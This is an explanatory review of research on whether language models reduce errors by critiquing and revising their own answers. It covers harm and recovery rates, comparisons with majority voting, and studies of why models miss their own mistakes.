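# Does Asking Language Models to Critique Themselves Reduce Errors?

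## What is self-critique, and how would we know it was only for show?

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by writing text one short piece (a token) at a time. Its answers are often wrong, and wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as right ones. A popular remedy is to have the same model review its answer, point out its faults, and write a better version. Self-critique is the second of these steps. It needs no retraining or new facts, only another prompt or two.

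Self-critique could reduce errors because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm a factorisation that took hours to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to expect a model to catch its own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raises the question of why a model that can reach the right answer on a second look would not have given it on the first. Both arguments are reasonable, so only measurement can settle the matter, and the measurements are easy to get wrong.

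### One round of critique and revision

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, divide self-critique into a first response, feedback on it, and a refined response. In an invented example, someone asks a model what a café will pay for 45 rolls if the bakery sells them only in packs of six, at $4 a pack. The model divides 45 by 6, gets 7.5 packs and answers $30. It is then prompted to look for problems in that answer, and it writes that the bakery does not split packs, so the café has to buy eight. When prompted again to rewrite the answer using this feedback, it gives the correct answer, $32.

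Suppose the model had first answered $32. The same second prompt could lead it to object that 45 divided by 6 is 7.5, not 8, so the answer overstates the price, and the rewrite would then replace the right answer with a wrong one. The two critiques sound equally diligent, and a reader who did not know the answer could not tell from the tone which to trust.

Real prompts are about as plain as this. One prompt from Huang and colleagues is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems to find. The critic prompt in Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, instead tells the model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, to flag an error only if it can name a specific one, and otherwise to report that it found none.

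In the café example the model learned nothing between its first answer and its last. Huang and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction: the same model revises with no new information, which rules out tools, tests, retrieved text and hints about correctness. External feedback is information from outside the model about the answer, such as the result of running a program, a proof checker's verdict or another reviewer's comment. On the page the two can look identical, since in both cases a model reads some criticism and rewrites. But a failed test tells the model something it did not have before. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, no amount of internal feedback can supply the missing fact. (Tools have their own failure, which is that the model may receive an accurate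 error message and blame the wrong line of code.)

Hints about correctness are the hardest kind of external feedback to notice. Some early experiments stopped asking the model to revise as soon as its answer matched the answer key, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. This setup has little practical use, because anyone who has the answer key has little need for the model. Huang and colleagues found that the reported gains disappeared when they removed the key.

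The practice dates from 2022. That June, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries, mainly to help human evaluators catch more flaws, and also had the models revise their own summaries. In December, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a critique-and-revise loop in *Constitutional AI* to remove harmful content from a model's replies, then trained the model on the revised replies. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) ran the loop with prompts alone. They reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks with OpenAI's models of the time, but a gain of at most 0.2 points on the mathematics task.

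Intelligence agencies are a fair comparison because they also prescribed adversarial checking before testing whether it worked. Their structured analytic techniques were written, step-by-step procedures meant to make analysts' reasoning explicit and less biased, much as a critique prompt is meant to do for a model.

### The four outcomes of a revision

Researchers can test a model on questions with known correct answers, scoring its responses before and after it revises them. Each response can stay right, stay wrong, change from right to wrong, or change from wrong to right. Only the last two outcomes change the model's accuracy.

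*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) defines two rates from these groups. The harm rate, H, is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. The recovery rate, R, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. The two rates have different denominators, which is important.

Let A be the model's initial accuracy. Out of every question asked, a fraction A starts right, and revision loses a share H of those, which costs A × H. A fraction 1 − A starts wrong, and revision repairs a share R of those, which adds (1 − A) × R. So:

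change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

This is bookkeeping, true of any set of questions by definition. Accuracy rises when (1 − A) × R is larger than A × H. Dividing both sides by H and by 1 − A gives the break-even condition: revision pays only if

R / H > A / (1 − A)

(If H is zero, the division fails, but any repair is then a gain.) The right-hand side is the number of initially right answers for each initially wrong one. It rises with accuracy because a better model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. It is 1 when the model starts at 50% accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and gives thresholds of 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above one in nineteen, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy overall even if revision repairs every error.

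Zhang, who covered 29 models, reports counts for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short reading passages.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 2,762 | 159 | 2,921 |
| Wrong at first | 122 | 227 | 349 |

The model began with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones, an accuracy (A) of 89.3%. In revising, it changed 159 right answers to wrong ones, a harm rate (H) of 5.4%, and corrected 122 wrong answers, a recovery rate (R) of 35.0%. That left it with 37 fewer right answers and lowered its accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. A wrong answer was 6.4 times as likely to be corrected as a right answer was to be lost (R/H), but the threshold for improvement was 8.4, the number of right answers the model started with for every wrong one (A/(1 − A)).

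If the model started at 50% accuracy with the same two rates, revision would correct 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoil 5.4% of its right ones, raising accuracy by 14.8 points. The gains and losses would cancel out at an initial accuracy of about 86.5%, only a little below Llama-3.1-70B's actual initial accuracy.

That last calculation holds H and R fixed, so it should not be treated as a forecast. A model that gets only half of its questions right is probably facing harder questions, and there is no reason to expect H and R to be the same on those. Reitich tested this with arithmetic problems of five depths. Rates estimated on all the depths together could mispredict the result when the mix of depths changed, and estimating them separately for each depth reduced the average error. A harm rate is specific to the model, task, prompt and kind of question.

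The break-even condition is also a reason to distrust studies that report only accuracy before and after. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, review its answers to 200 grade-school mathematics problems, and the number right fell from 191 to 183. Reitich calculates that GPT-4 could have spoiled eight right answers and repaired none of its nine errors, or repaired all nine and spoiled seventeen right answers, or done something in between. The recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A model that cannot find its own mistakes would need a quite different remedy from one that finds them all but also changes right answers.

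### Telling a working critique from a performance

A critique is performative if it looks like checking but its content does not help correct the answer. This definition depends only on what happens to the answers, so an experimenter can test it without knowing whether the model is sincere or what goes on inside it.

One test of self-critique is whether it fixes more answers than it breaks. Some critiques fail this test because they change nothing. When Madaan and colleagues ran their loop on mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of them was that everything looked good. ChatGPT had got about a quarter of the problems wrong on its first try, so at least three in four of its wrong answers must have received that feedback. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports a more extreme case with Reflexion, a method in which the model retries only if it judges its own answer wrong.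 Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, judged its answers correct on all 300 problems, so it never retried, and nothing in the output revealed this.

A fair test of self-critique states the full task in the first prompt. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write a passage using all of 20 to 30 given words, and self-critique raised the score from 44 to 67. But most of that gain came from saying at the feedback stage that all the words must appear, which the original prompt had not clearly done. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8 without critique, and adding the critique loop lowered the score to 75.1.

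Even if answers improve after self-critique, the content of the critique may not matter, because a second pass gives the model another attempt at the problem whatever text comes in between. One can test this by keeping the question and first answer fixed and replacing the critique with a vague one, an irrelevant one or none. If the revised answers are just as good, the critique was for show, however sharp it sounds. Madaan and colleagues ran a version of this test. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none, so the content clearly mattered on that task. When the task was to make code run faster, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, compared with 23.9 for the first draft. More than half of that small gain was achieved with generic feedback, which was no more specific than a request for efficiency.

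More recently, *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tested revision with and without critique. In the full procedure, small open models wrote eight solutions to each problem and put each solution through four rounds of critique and revision, and the most common final answer was chosen. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with a plain vote over eight solutions and 58.0% with the full procedure. With the critique removed and the rewriting kept, it still scored 55.6%, so on these figures the critique accounted for 2.4 points of a gain of nearly 29.

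The remaining test is about price. A loop with three rounds of critique takes seven calls to the model: one to answer, three to criticise and three to rewrite. Those seven calls could have gone on seven separate attempts at the question, with the most common answer winning. This is a majority vote, also known as self-consistency when a single model supplies all the answers. It works because right answers agree with each other while wrong ones tend to scatter. Even on a yes-or-no question, where wrong answers cannot scatter, a model that is right 60% of the time on each independent try will win a vote of seven about 71% of the time. (It will also lose such votes more often than before on questions where it is usually wrong, so voting is no cure for a firm misconception.)

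A budget-matched comparison gives each method the same number of calls or tokens. Without it, researchers cannot separate the benefit of criticism from the benefit of more tries. Kamoi and colleagues require anyone who claims that self-correction beats other methods to compare them using similar amounts of computation. Saunders and colleagues had already conceded in 2022 that critiques might not be competitive after controlling for computing power.

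Mirzaei applied the rule strictly, counting every token that a method generated, including critiques, and comparing each method with a vote that used the same number of tokens. The tests used three versions of Qwen2.5, with up to 7 billion parameters, on math problems. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In all 18 where a model inspected its own output, the method scored below the vote, though only ten of those differences were reliable. This is good evidence about small models but thin evidence about large ones, because the models tested are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

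The large gain that Bilal and colleagues report is not a clear counter-example because, as they acknowledge, they matched the number of solutions but not the amount of computation. Each of their eight solutions took one call to write and then three calls in each of four rounds, for a total of 104 calls per problem, while the plain vote used eight. The comparison doesn't show how a vote over a hundred solutions would have done.

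Self-critique that fixes some errors, but fewer than a majority vote would, is inefficient rather than only for show, and the model calls are better used elsewhere. But voting doesn't work for essays, because no two match word for word and so there is no most common one to pick. Madaan and colleagues instead showed people one refined output beside four fresh ones from ChatGPT, and people still preferred the refined one. This is some evidence that critique helps with writing in ways that more attempts do not, although it measures what readers prefer rather than how many errors remain.

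## How often does a second look by the same model raise accuracy?

### The early dispute

Madaan and colleagues reported gains with GPT-4 on all seven of their tasks, but six had no single right answer: writing dialogue replies, reversing the sentiment of reviews, coining acronyms, speeding up code, making code easier to read, and writing passages around a list of words. GPT-4 barely improved on the seventh task, solving mathematics problems that each had one right answer.

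The largest gain came in dialogue, where GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. These scores are the percentages of head-to-head comparisons won by the first reply and by the refined one, so a judge who saw no difference would give each 50. The refined reply won about three times in four, which shows a clear preference for it but does not mean that GPT-4 gave 49 more correct answers per hundred.

According to Madaan and colleagues, the result in mathematics was poor because the models could not tell whether an answer contained an error. When the model received outside feedback that its answer was wrong, the gain grew to more than five points.

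Huang and colleagues measured how much such outside help matters. GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The score rose to 89.7% when the researchers used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, but fell to 38.1% after one round without the key. Each further round with the key is in effect another guess with one option ruled out. When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself whether to switch answers, the researchers suggest, the request to find problems pushed it towards wrong options that sounded relevant.

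Stronger models lost less accuracy. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on grade-school mathematics after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model in the study, lost half a percentage point on both mathematics and common sense when the prompt only asked it to verify its answer. That is one question out of the 200 in each test, so the result is closer to no gain than to damage.

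To find out why results conflicted, Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work published up to May 2024. They found that studies often had not started from the best answer the model could give with the same information. In one Reflexion experiment, the feedback came from comparing the model's response with the correct answer. In *Constitutional AI*, the models removed harmful content from replies they had not been asked to keep harmless. Some *Self-Refine* tasks used a sound critique prompt but a first prompt whose instructions or worked examples did not fit the task. Setting such cases aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a prompted model successfully corrected itself on general tasks.

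They allowed for exceptions, all of them tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, and calculating the result shows whether an attempt worked.

### Tasks with something to check

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* follows up on those exceptions. Stav and colleagues chose tasks where they thought a second look might help, so their success rate is weak evidence about tasks in general. Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability. The model receives a list of clauses such as "x1 is true, or x4 is false, or x7 is true" and must find values that satisfy every clause. Finding them can be very hard, but checking a proposed set only requires checking each clause in turn.

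For satisfiability problems and three word games, the model answered and then received its answer back with an instruction to check it and keep or revise it. Two reasoning tests, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (23 kinds of difficult puzzle) and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert knowledge), had a separate critique step between the answer and the revision. The table gives scores before and after revision, with an asterisk where the gain was statistically significant.

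| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (%) | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| Extra Hard, short answer (%) | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| Extra Hard, multiple choice (%) | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
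| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (%) | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle (0 to 1) | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37* | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28* | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman (%) | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7* | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames (points) | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29* | 1.89 → 2.07* |

(The last column combines two models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did the satisfiability, Extra Hard and Codenames tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the rest after Google withdrew the preview.)

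Scores rose in 31 of the 35 cells, and 19 of those gains were significant. This is a much better record than Huang and colleagues found, but the gains have different causes. The counts that Stav and colleagues give for each outcome allow one to work out recovery and harm rates, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 they look like this:

| Task | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy |
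|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +18.0 points |
| Extra Hard, short answer | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | +3.2 points |
| Extra Hard, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 points |

On satisfiability problems, Haiku corrected most of its wrong answers and kept all of its right ones, as successful checking should. On Humanity's Last Exam, it first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly, then changed 17 of those answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose because it also changed 22 of its 178 wrong answers to right ones. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so a model that starts at 11% can improve just by changing many of its answers, which is not really error correction.

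The satisfiability result also has a weakness, because the second prompt added a procedure. The first prompt asked for values that satisfy all the clauses, while the second told the model to verify each clause step by step and fix any errors. Stav and colleagues checked that the second prompt added no new facts about the task, but a single prompt asking the model to solve, check and repair might have produced some of the gain. This is a milder form of the weak-first-prompt problem that Kamoi and colleagues described.

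To test whether ease of checking explains the pattern more broadly, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate the 23 puzzle types in Extra Hard on how easily a solver could verify an answer and how much reasoning the puzzle took. Average gains from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning, but only 0.05 with first-pass accuracy (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). Revision raised accuracy by 13.4 points on Web of Lies, where the solver works out who is telling the truth, and lowered it by 4.3 points on film recommendations, where there is almost nothing to check.

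These correlations are based on 23 puzzle types and ratings from language models, and some results don't fit the pattern well. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver deduces from clues who lives in which house, gained the most (16.2 points) despite a middling verifiability rating. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation with verifiability was only 0.13, perhaps because the model had few errors left to fix.

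A second look can lower a model's score in the word games, where there is no definite error to find. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words and away from the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on 98.7% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues interpret this as the model replacing clues wholesale instead of picking out the bad ones. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved, so a high revision rate is a warning sign but doesn't always mean a lower score.

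Small score differences in these games mean little. Mistral's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though it changed 0.0% of its guesses, to one decimal place.

### Twenty-nine open models

Zhang ran a broader test with less favourable tasks. It covered 29 models with publicly available weights and up to 123 billion parameters, using three sets of questions: BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about passages; GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems; and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Results are available for 82 of the 87 combinations of model and task.

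| Task | Combinations | First-pass accuracy | Lower after revision | Unchanged | Higher | Largest fall | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 78–91% | 20 | 0 | 8 | 60.9 points | 1.7 points |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10–95% | 10 | 2 | 16 | 12.1 points | 25.5 points |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 54–85% | 9 | 3 | 14 | 41.2 points | 27.6 points |

Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations. On BoolQ, it changed by less than a point for 18 of the 28 models, but five models lost more than four points and none gained more than 1.7.

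Devstral 2, the largest model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Random guessing would get about half of these yes/no questions right, so poor judgement probably doesn't explain the drop. Zhang marks an answer wrong if the software cannot read it, and lost or badly formatted answers could cause a drop this large.

Some of the big gains also look odd. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, the largest improvement on that task, but many models had very low first-pass scores there. Zhang reports 21.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Mirzaei measured 88.7% for the same model on 150 GSM8K questions when it could write out its working. Zhang's set-up probably gave many models too little room to reason on the first try. A second pass would then help by adding some of the missing reasoning, even if the model never found an error.

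On Corr2Cause, three models had the same initial accuracy, 84.77%. The most likely reason is that they answered "no" to every question and "no" is the correct answer that often. If so, Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% may mostly reflect a shift towards answering "no". The revision prompt for this task included an instruction to correct an answer that the premise did not justify, which also pushes models towards "no".

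An unchanged score can overstate how often a model chose to keep its answers. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision. In this run, the model acted as a verifier and could keep or change each answer. It chose to keep 869 answers, and the software kept another 432 by default, a third of all the answers kept.

#### Changing the prompt

Zhang also tested whether better wording would help, using 11 models on BoolQ. Zhang kept the first answers fixed and varied only the revision prompt. A neutral prompt told the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pressed the model, mildly or strongly, to keep its answer, and two pressed it to switch.

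On this task, average accuracy fell with all five prompts, though least with the neutral one. Compared with that prompt, those that urged the model more strongly to switch answers added more errors than corrections. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, so the exact ranking of the prompts is uncertain. Huang and colleagues also found no net gain from revision when they varied their prompts.

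#### Predicting when to revise

If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, one could try to use it only where it helps. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide from the first answer alone whether to accept it or send it back for revision. The gates use features such as how confident the model was in its wording, the answer's length and whether it had the right format.

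The best example is Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, where accuracy was 80.8% with every first answer kept, 72.3% with every answer revised, and 86.0% with the gate. The gate accepted 276 revisions that corrected wrong answers and 106 that made correct answers wrong. It added little for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, where accuracy was 43.6% with the gate and 43.0% with every answer revised. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the gate left accuracy at 56.1%, whereas revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%.

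Zhang then added a layer that chose, for each combination of model and task, whether to always keep the first answer, always revise it, or use the gate. The chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations.

Zhang calls these gating results exploratory. The surviving records do not identify the gate version behind every row or confirm that the test questions were separate from the training questions, and some of the reported coverage figures contradict one another. A gate also needs questions with known answers to train on. The idea is sensible, and the Qwen2.5-7B result is large enough to be worth repeating, but it is too early to count on gains of that size.

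### Why the two studies disagree

Whether a second look raises accuracy depends partly on the type of task. A model that rechecks a satisfiability answer can find a specific clause that fails, and if every clause holds, that is a good reason to keep the answer. A model that rereads a BoolQ passage can only compare its new reading with its earlier one. BoolQ questions also have only two possible answers, so changing a right answer always makes it wrong.

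Initial accuracy matters too, since a model that is mostly right has more correct answers to lose at the same harm rate. Nearly all the BoolQ models began above 80%, whereas most of the models in Stav and colleagues' study began below 50% on the reasoning tests. But a model that starts with high accuracy can still improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 began at 75.6% on satisfiability and gained 18 points because it changed no correct answers to wrong ones.

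The procedures also differ. Stav and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts for each task, while Zhang used different prompts and rules for different models, with short length limits in at least some runs. One Phi-4 reasoning model hit its limit on 650 of 1,319 first attempts at GSM8K, so the second pass partly served to let it finish its reasoning. A tally such as "20 of 28" therefore combines results from several procedures, and another laboratory using one careful prompt throughout could get a different count.

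Of these explanations, ease of checking has the best support, because it also accounts for differences between puzzle types within a single study.

### Compared with fresh attempts

Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single pass. Their revision procedures took two or three calls to the model, and they did not test using the extra calls for independent attempts instead. They list sampling and self-consistency as future work.

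Results from Huang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between self-critique and majority voting when each uses three model calls. GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% on GSM8K with its initial answers and 75.1% after one round of critique and revision. In a separate experiment with a slightly older version of the model, a single answer scored 76.7% and a majority vote over three answers scored 82.5%, a gain of nearly six points.

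In Mirzaei's more careful comparison on small models, *Self-Refine* was exactly as accurate as a single answer in five of six settings and 2.6 points less accurate in the sixth. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 66.7% on competition mathematics with or without the critique loop, which used almost five times as many tokens as a single answer. A majority vote using the same number of tokens as the loop scored 73.0%.

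Mirzaei also tested a different kind of second look, in which the model reads eight of its own solutions and picks the best. He compared this with taking the most common answer among the same eight solutions. With Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics, the model's pick was right 52.0% of the time, while the most common answer was right 69.3% of the time. With the 7B version, the gap shrank to 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, mainly because the larger model picked the most common answer more often. When it picked a different answer and one of the two was right, the most common answer was still usually the correct one.

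That evidence all comes from mathematics, where correct answers match and voting works best. Voting would be a less suitable comparison for satisfiability problems, because a formula can have many valid solutions and correct answers can therefore differ. A fairer test there would be to sample new solutions and have the model check each one, which would show whether the benefit comes from revising or only from checking.

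Results for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, are mixed. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and found that a vote over independent solutions beat repeated revision. The difference was clearest for Qwen3 and for Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt "Please re-answer" also did better than one asking the model to find and fix problems in its answer. The test was small, but this second finding suggests that the criticism itself is not what helps.

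*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite result, also at matched budgets. It tested five open models with at least 20 billion parameters, comparing three, six or nine steps of refining an answer with the same number of independent chains. The sequential method combined the answers from the different steps, giving more weight to those the model had written with more certainty. Because this method also changes the voting rule, its advantage may not come from the revisions.

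*CoRefine* (2026) also uses confidence, in this case to decide when to stop refining. On AIME 2024 the method scored 90.0%, against 90.6% for a vote over 20 solutions, with about a fifth of the tokens. On a harder competition, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model beat the 20-solution vote by 11.7 points with nearly the same number of tokens. This is the best evidence here that revision can compete with voting, but it applies to revision with a stopping rule, which an instruction to criticise every answer lacks.

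The critic can also be a separate model. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini a supervisor from the same model family. On programming problems, the model scored 50.0% when the supervisor commented on each step of the solution, compared with 41.7% for a vote over five answers. When the supervisor commented only on the final outcome, the score was 37.9%. Detailed criticism seems to have been worthwhile here, but the voting method had no supervisor, so the result does not show what a model can do by criticising itself.

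### Recent commercial models

Most of the evidence so far concerns open models or old commercial ones. *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts* (November 2026) tested three recent small commercial models on 100 scientific plots, which GPT-5.4 scored against a rubric. Critique and revision raised Gemini 3 Flash's scores by an estimated 5.3 to 11.6 points. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the plausible range for the change in score included zero, and the revised plot beat the original about as often as it lost.

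Gemini also had the weakest first drafts of the three models, and all three improved most where the first draft was poor. Some of that improvement would happen with any redraw, because a second attempt at an unusually bad plot tends to be better. A critic that can see the finished plot may also have information that the model lacked when it made the first draft, so this is not a pure case of intrinsic self-correction.

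None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The closest was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Stav and colleagues tested on roughly 500 short-answer puzzles. Critique and revision corrected about nine of its wrong answers and made about two of its right answers wrong. Of the other four models, only DeepSeek V3.1 had a better ratio of corrections to new errors. But Gemini started with so few errors that revision raised its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, while tripling the number of calls. A stronger model might gain even less, particularly if it already rechecks its work while reasoning. But it might also introduce few new errors on harder questions, where there are more wrong answers to correct, and then revision would help more.

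## Why does a model miss errors in its own answer?

To correct a mistake, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault and repair it. Comparing scores before and after revision can't show which step failed, so some researchers have tested the steps separately.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) used 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, to five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects through a series of swaps. For four of the five kinds, people with no special training marked the first wrong step in each solution. They agreed almost perfectly, so the errors were not subtle. Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.9% of the time.

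Models also struggled to tell whether a solution contained any mistake at all. About 85% of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, so a critic that marked every solution wrong would score 78 out of 100 on F1, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. GPT-4, judging one step at a time, scored between 76 and 86 depending on the puzzle. When models wrote out their reasoning about each step, they more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm.

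One experiment tested repair alone by giving PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake. PaLM 2 rewrote that step, with up to eight tries to produce a different one, and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, whereas restarting from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%. Knowing the location clearly helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. The location is also external feedback, since the model learns from it that there is a mistake to fix.

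Newer models also have trouble locating errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to find the first wrong step in a math solution, even when they are given a correct solution to compare it with.

A model can fail to report an error even when its internal activity contains signs of one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained small classifiers on the internal activity of models adding three-digit numbers. The classifiers predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's sum was right. However, they were trained using the correct answers, which a model doesn't have when it criticises itself, so it may be unable to use the same signal.

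*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason a model misses its own errors. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and in four models with under 4 billion parameters, the middle layers checked a sum before the later layers had finished computing it. The check mostly compared the numbers in the text with each other, so "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples" might pass because the two 16s match. When the researchers fed activity from later layers back into earlier ones, the models became much better at detecting errors. This is direct evidence about the mechanism, but only for single-digit sums in very small models.

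### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models leave errors alone because they can't correct them or don't try. It puts the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply, which the model can then continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model responds. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the necessary knowledge but hasn't applied it to its own reply.

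Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model reaches the right final answer, so it measures noticing, locating and repairing an error together. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy on the three sets of errors.

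| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 grade-school math solutions with a planted mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder math solutions with a mistake that a language model had made | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Two commercial models had smaller blind spots, averaging 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's message, but 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply.

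For the last column of the table, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without retraining. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

However, every case in the benchmark contains an error, so a word that prompts doubt can only help. The experiment measures a kind of recovery rate for "Wait" but not a harm rate (how often the word leads a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one).

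The two placements differ in their position in the conversation as well as in whose words they are. A model may stop after a reply that already states an answer, because the reply looks finished, while a user's message calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of position. The 64.5% figure therefore measures how often models fail to correct themselves unprompted. The blind spot could be smaller when a critique prompt asks for a review in a new turn.

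### Planted and natural errors

An error that an experimenter inserts into an answer may be unlike any the model would make. If the error is "1 + 1 = 3", for example, the model has the knowledge needed to correct it. A model may make its own mistakes because it lacks such knowledge.

Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and moved each one into a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of errors. When the errors came from a user, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of those planted in answers to grade-school problems, but only 6.4% of those it had made itself on a collection of math problems. Some of that difference is due to harder problems, since the 6.4% rose to 12.5% without the two hardest sources.

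Tsui treats these percentages as a minimum, because a model that misses an error in a user's message may still know how to correct it. With a better prompt, models might correct more errors. Still, the result suggests that presenting a small model's answer as a user's message would fix few of the mistakes such models actually make.

Tests that use planted errors can also overstate how well a model critiques its own work, because the model didn't write those errors. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judge work too kindly when they have just written it themselves.

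### Training that rarely shows a correction

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for models usually write polished ones, without a false start followed by a correction. In five ordinary training collections, the median example contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". In two collections of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. (Reasoning text is much longer, which accounts for some of the difference.)

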